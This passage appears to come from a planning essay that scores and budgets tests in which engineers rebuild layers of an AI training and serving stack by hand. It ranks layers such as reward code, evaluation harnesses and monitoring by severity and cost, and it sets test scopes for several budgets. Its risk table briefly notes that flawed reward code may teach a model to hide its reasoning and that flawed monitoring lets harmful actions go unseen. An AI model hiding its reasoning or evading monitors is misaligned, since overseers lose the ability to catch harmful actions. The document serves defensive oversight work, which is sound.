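| Tokenizer | 2: model learns less well | 2: most faults garble text | 3: every layer that handles tokens | 1: fixed once training starts | 2: mixed |
| Model code | 2: worse predictions | 2: clear only with trained weights | 3: training, tests and service | 1: published design | 2: mixed |
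| Optimizer | 2: weaker model, false comparisons | 3: loss still falls | 2: checkpoints and parallel training | 2: replaced last year | 3: agents wrote it |
| Parallel training | 2: copies drift apart | 3: loss still falls | 2: optimizer and checkpoints | 3: new for each cluster | 2: mixed |
| Checkpoints | 1: lost work | 2: appears on restart | 2: training and service | 2: follows the parallel setup | 2: mixed |
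| GPU kernels | 1: a library version can replace them | 2: small numerical errors | 3: training, tests and service | 3: new for each chip | 3: agents wrote them |
| Collective communication | 1: NCCL can replace it | 2: sums look plausible | 2: training and large models in service | 1: rarely changes | 1: nobody here ever wrote it |
| Reward code | 3: may teach a model to hide its reasoning | 3: scores look plausible | 2: all reinforcement learning | 3: new tasks every month | 3: agents wrote it |
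| Evaluation harness | 3: a dangerous ability looks absent | 3: a wrong score looks like any other | 1: only the decision to release | 3: new tests for every release | 2: mixed |
| Inference engine | 2: users and tests get different answers | 3: answers stay fluent | 3: training, tests and service | 3: frequent rewrites | 1: people still repair it |
| Monitoring | 3: a harmful action goes unseen | 3: no alert looks like no problem | 1: only the people who respond | 3: frequent changes to filters | 2: mixed |

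To set these scores against costs, the examiner has to combine them into one number. Adding ranks has the faults described earlier, so a difference of a point or two means very little. This company counts severity three times and difficulty of noticing twice:

value = 3(S − 1) + 2(N − 1) + (D − 1) + (C − 1) + (P − 1),

where the letters stand for the five scores in the order of the table. Subtracting 1 gives a layer with the lowest score on everything a value of zero. Otherwise a trivial layer would look like a bargain if it took only a few days.

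### What each layer costs

Two people rebuild each layer separately, because one person's bad week is weak evidence of how a team would perform. The examiner needs two more weeks to prepare the test for data filtering, parallel training, the inference engine or monitoring, and one week for any other layer.

Courses provide the best available figures for effort. Stanford gives CS336 five units, which nominally means about 150 hours of work over the ten-week term. People who follow it in their own time can need closer to 200 hours, or five working weeks, including lectures. The costs below allow 12.5 weeks per participant for data filtering, the tokenizer, model code, the optimizer, a kernel and parallel training, because a company's code is messier than a course's and comes without a carefully written handout.

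*tiny-llm*, a course by the programmer skyzh on building an inference engine, covers the model code in its first week and stored results, attention kernels and batching in its second. The third week, which is unfinished, includes dividing the memory into pages. Three weeks per person therefore seems reasonable for an engine that is correct but slow.

| Layer | What participants write | Person-weeks | Value | Value per person-week |
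|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | The code that prepares the grader's input | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Tokenizer | The whole layer | 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Optimizer | The update rule and memory-saving options | 3 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Evaluation harness | Prompts, answer extraction and scoring for one set of tests | 4 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Monitoring | Log checks and the path from an alert to a person | 6 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Model code | Forward and backward pass | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
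| GPU kernels | A plain attention kernel | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Collective communication | A ring all-reduce | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Inference engine | A slow, correct engine | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |
| Parallel training | A split over a few GPUs, checked against one | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Data filtering | Text extraction, filters and deduplication | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Checkpoints | Saving, and resuming on fewer GPUs | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

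The tester first removes the three layers with a severity of 1, because they remain unimportant to safety claims however much they change or are neglected. The tester also removes the tokenizer, since a program can check its output on millions of strings. The tester then works through the remaining layers, starting with those that offer the most value per person-week.

Some layers depend on others and have to be included with them. An inference engine can't run without model code, so the two form a package with a value of 19 for 12 person-weeks, or about 1.6 per week. Parallel training needs both the model code and the optimizer. *Robust Portfolio Modeling with Incomplete Cost Information and Project Interdependencies* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2008) presents a way to handle such dependencies when an organisation chooses between projects, but a dozen layers are few enough to work through by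 hand.

### What 10, 40 and 150 person-weeks buy

With 10 person-weeks, the company can test the reward code, the optimizer and the evaluation harness, which together take 9 person-weeks and have a total value of 39. This leaves out monitoring, where a fault would be just as severe as one in the reward code or the evaluation harness, but which takes 6 person-weeks to test. The company should at least plant some harmful actions in its logs and see whether anyone receives an alert.

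With two more person-weeks, 12 in total, the company could make a better choice and test reward code, the harness and monitoring, for a total value of 41. But at 13, the highest total value, 47, comes from dropping monitoring again and adding the optimizer and model code. Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2006), in *Incomplete Cost and Budget Information in Robust Portfolio Modeling*, look for the budget at which a project should surely be selected. Judged by total value alone, monitoring reaches that point only at 15 person-weeks, when it returns to the selection. It makes little sense to drop a layer because the budget has grown, so the tester should reserve time for all the layers with a severity of 3 as soon as the budget can cover them, and apply the ratio to whatever remains.

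With a budget of 40 person-weeks, the company can cover all but one of the eight remaining layers. All eight would take 47, so it has to drop one of the three that take the longest. Dropping data filtering loses 10 points, while dropping the inference engine or parallel training loses 11. The company therefore drops data filtering and checks it with counts of repeats and file fingerprints instead. This brings the total to 37 person-weeks, and the other 3 can go to boundary tests, such as comparing token probabilities between the rebuilt engine and the training code. Checkpoints, kernels and collective communication remain out of scope.

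With a budget of 150 person-weeks, the company could cover all eight layers and 6 weeks of boundary tests in 53, then use most of the rest to test in more depth. It could rebuild the grader's input for 20 more families of training tasks (40 person-weeks), five more harnesses (20), and one test environment from its written description, including the network settings (10). That brings the total to 123. The company would do better to keep the remaining 27 for repeating the reward, harness and monitoring tests after the software changes than to spend them on a fast kernel, which adds little to a safety claim.

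### Changing the weights

The weights are arbitrary, so the tester can check which choices survive under other weights. Mild, Liesiö and Salo (2005) do this in *RPM* by discarding any set of projects if another affordable set beats it under every weighting. A project that appears in all the surviving sets is a safe choice, one that appears in none can be dropped, and the rest depend on judgement.

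Eight sets of layers fit within a budget of 10 person-weeks but leave no room for another layer. Five of them score no higher than the company's choice on any criterion and lower on at least one. The table gives the total points of the other three after subtracting 1 from each score.

| Scope | Severity | Noticing | Dependents | Change | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code, harness, optimizer | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
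| Reward code, harness, model code | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward code, optimizer, model code | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

All three sets include reward code. The sets with model code can rank above the company's choice only because of their dependents, so the company's choice remains the best as long as severity and difficulty of noticing each count at least as much as dependents. Dependents should probably only break ties, so the weights matter very little here.

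The same condition keeps reward code, the harness, monitoring, the optimizer and model code in the 40-week scope. The tester then only has to choose which time-consuming layer to leave out. That would be data filtering, or the inference engine if lack of practice counted for more than dependents and rate of change combined.

The choice of layers is more sensitive to the scores and costs than to the weights. If the company worried more about someone poisoning its training data and raised the severity of data filtering to 3, that layer would enter the scope and either parallel training or the engine would leave it. If the engine took 16 person-weeks instead of 8, data filtering would replace it. Improving these two estimates would therefore be a better use of time than debating the weights.

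### Changing the purpose

Adding up values works for safety claims because each layer supports its own claim, but it doesn't work if the company wants to restore service. Severity is then 3 for the engine, since nobody gets an answer without one, but an engine fast enough for essential traffic might take 24 person-weeks to rebuild. Its value of 14 works out to about 0.6 per person-week, the lowest of any layer the service needs. A tester who followed this ratio would choose all the other layers before the engine, and the service still couldn't run without it.

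The British rule about testing the whole chain is a better guide for settling the scope. The examiner lists everything the service needs, decides which parts the company can safely supply, and pays for the rest together. Training a model from scratch needs the same approach.

| Budget | Check safety claims | Restore service | Train from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reward code, harness, optimizer (9) | Company's model on a public engine, checkpoints (9) | Tokenizer, model code, optimizer (9) |
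| 40 | The same, with monitoring, model code, slow engine and parallel training (37) | Model code, checkpoints, fast engine, monitoring (39) | Data filtering, tokenizer, model code, optimizer, parallel training, checkpoints, reward code (36) |
| 150 | Data filtering as well, and many more graders and harnesses (123) | Tokenizer and kernels as well, a fast kernel and an outage drill (95) | All twelve layers, a fast engine, a fast kernel and a joint training run (146) |

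The 10-person-week scope includes the public inference engine because moving the company's model onto one might take only 4 person-weeks. The fast attention kernel takes about 40 person-weeks, which covers four months for each of two specialists plus preparation. Participants in the 40-week scope for training from scratch don't write an inference engine, so the examiner has to supply one for reinforcement learning.

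No layer is in all three scopes at 10 person-weeks. At 40, only model code is in all three, and although it would rank low by itself, it is included because other layers need it. Reward code stays in the safety scope however the scores are weighted, but it doesn't belong in a test of restoring service. A company that hasn't agreed on the purpose of its test therefore can't settle the scope by refining the scores. Splitting 10 person-weeks between purposes would probably cover only half of each chain of dependent layers.

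### Should the company announce the scope?

If staff know that the test will cover the optimizer, they will practise writing optimizers and may neglect everything else. European regulators keep their tests secret from a bank's defenders for a related reason. The European Commission reasons that staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome. Participants in a rebuild test will know about it, because they have to write code without their AI tools, so the tester can hide only the choice of layers.

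Practising for the test is legitimate, though, because an engineer who learns to write an optimizer in order to pass can still write one afterwards, which is what the company wanted. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, an economic analysis of school exams, Lazear (2006) argues that the best policy depends on how hard the material is to learn. When it is hard, it is better to announce exactly what the test will cover.

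Suppose the examiner will test 3 of 12 layers, and staff would spend up to 12 days preparing for a layer they knew would be tested. If they don't know which layers will be tested, each has a one in four chance, so it seems worth only 3 days of preparation. Staff would then prepare for all 12 layers if a refresher takes 2 days per layer, but for none if it takes 5, even though they would have prepared for the three tested layers had those been announced. The examiner should therefore announce layers that take long to prepare for, such as parallel training and the inference engine, well in advance, and leave small ones, such as the optimizer and the grader's input, unannounced. If the aim is only to measure today's skill, it makes sense to keep more of the layers secret.

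The simplest way to keep the scope secret is to announce it late. Participants keep two weeks free and learn on the first morning what they have to build. But the examiner must prepare every layer that might come up, and preparing all twelve takes 16 person-weeks, which is more than the smallest budget. With 10 person-weeks, the examiner could use the spare week to prepare model code as well, then choose randomly between model code and the harness. The draw should favour the harness, perhaps three times in four, because of its severity.

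A tester can randomly add layers from outside the scope so that no layer is completely safe to forget, much like the rotating samples described earlier. In the 40-week scope, the tester could use the last 3 weeks for a surprise rebuild of a tokenizer or ring all-reduce, but would then have to drop the boundary tests.

Boundary tests are harder to rehearse for than tests of single layers. Eight layers make 28 pairs, and even though many pairs never exchange data, the rest are too many for staff to memorise an answer for each. The examiner can also change details that a memorised solution would get wrong, such as which weights decay or how the batch is split.

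Managers can defeat all of these measures by sending their best engineer for each announced layer. The examiner should choose the participants at random from everyone the company would call if that layer failed.
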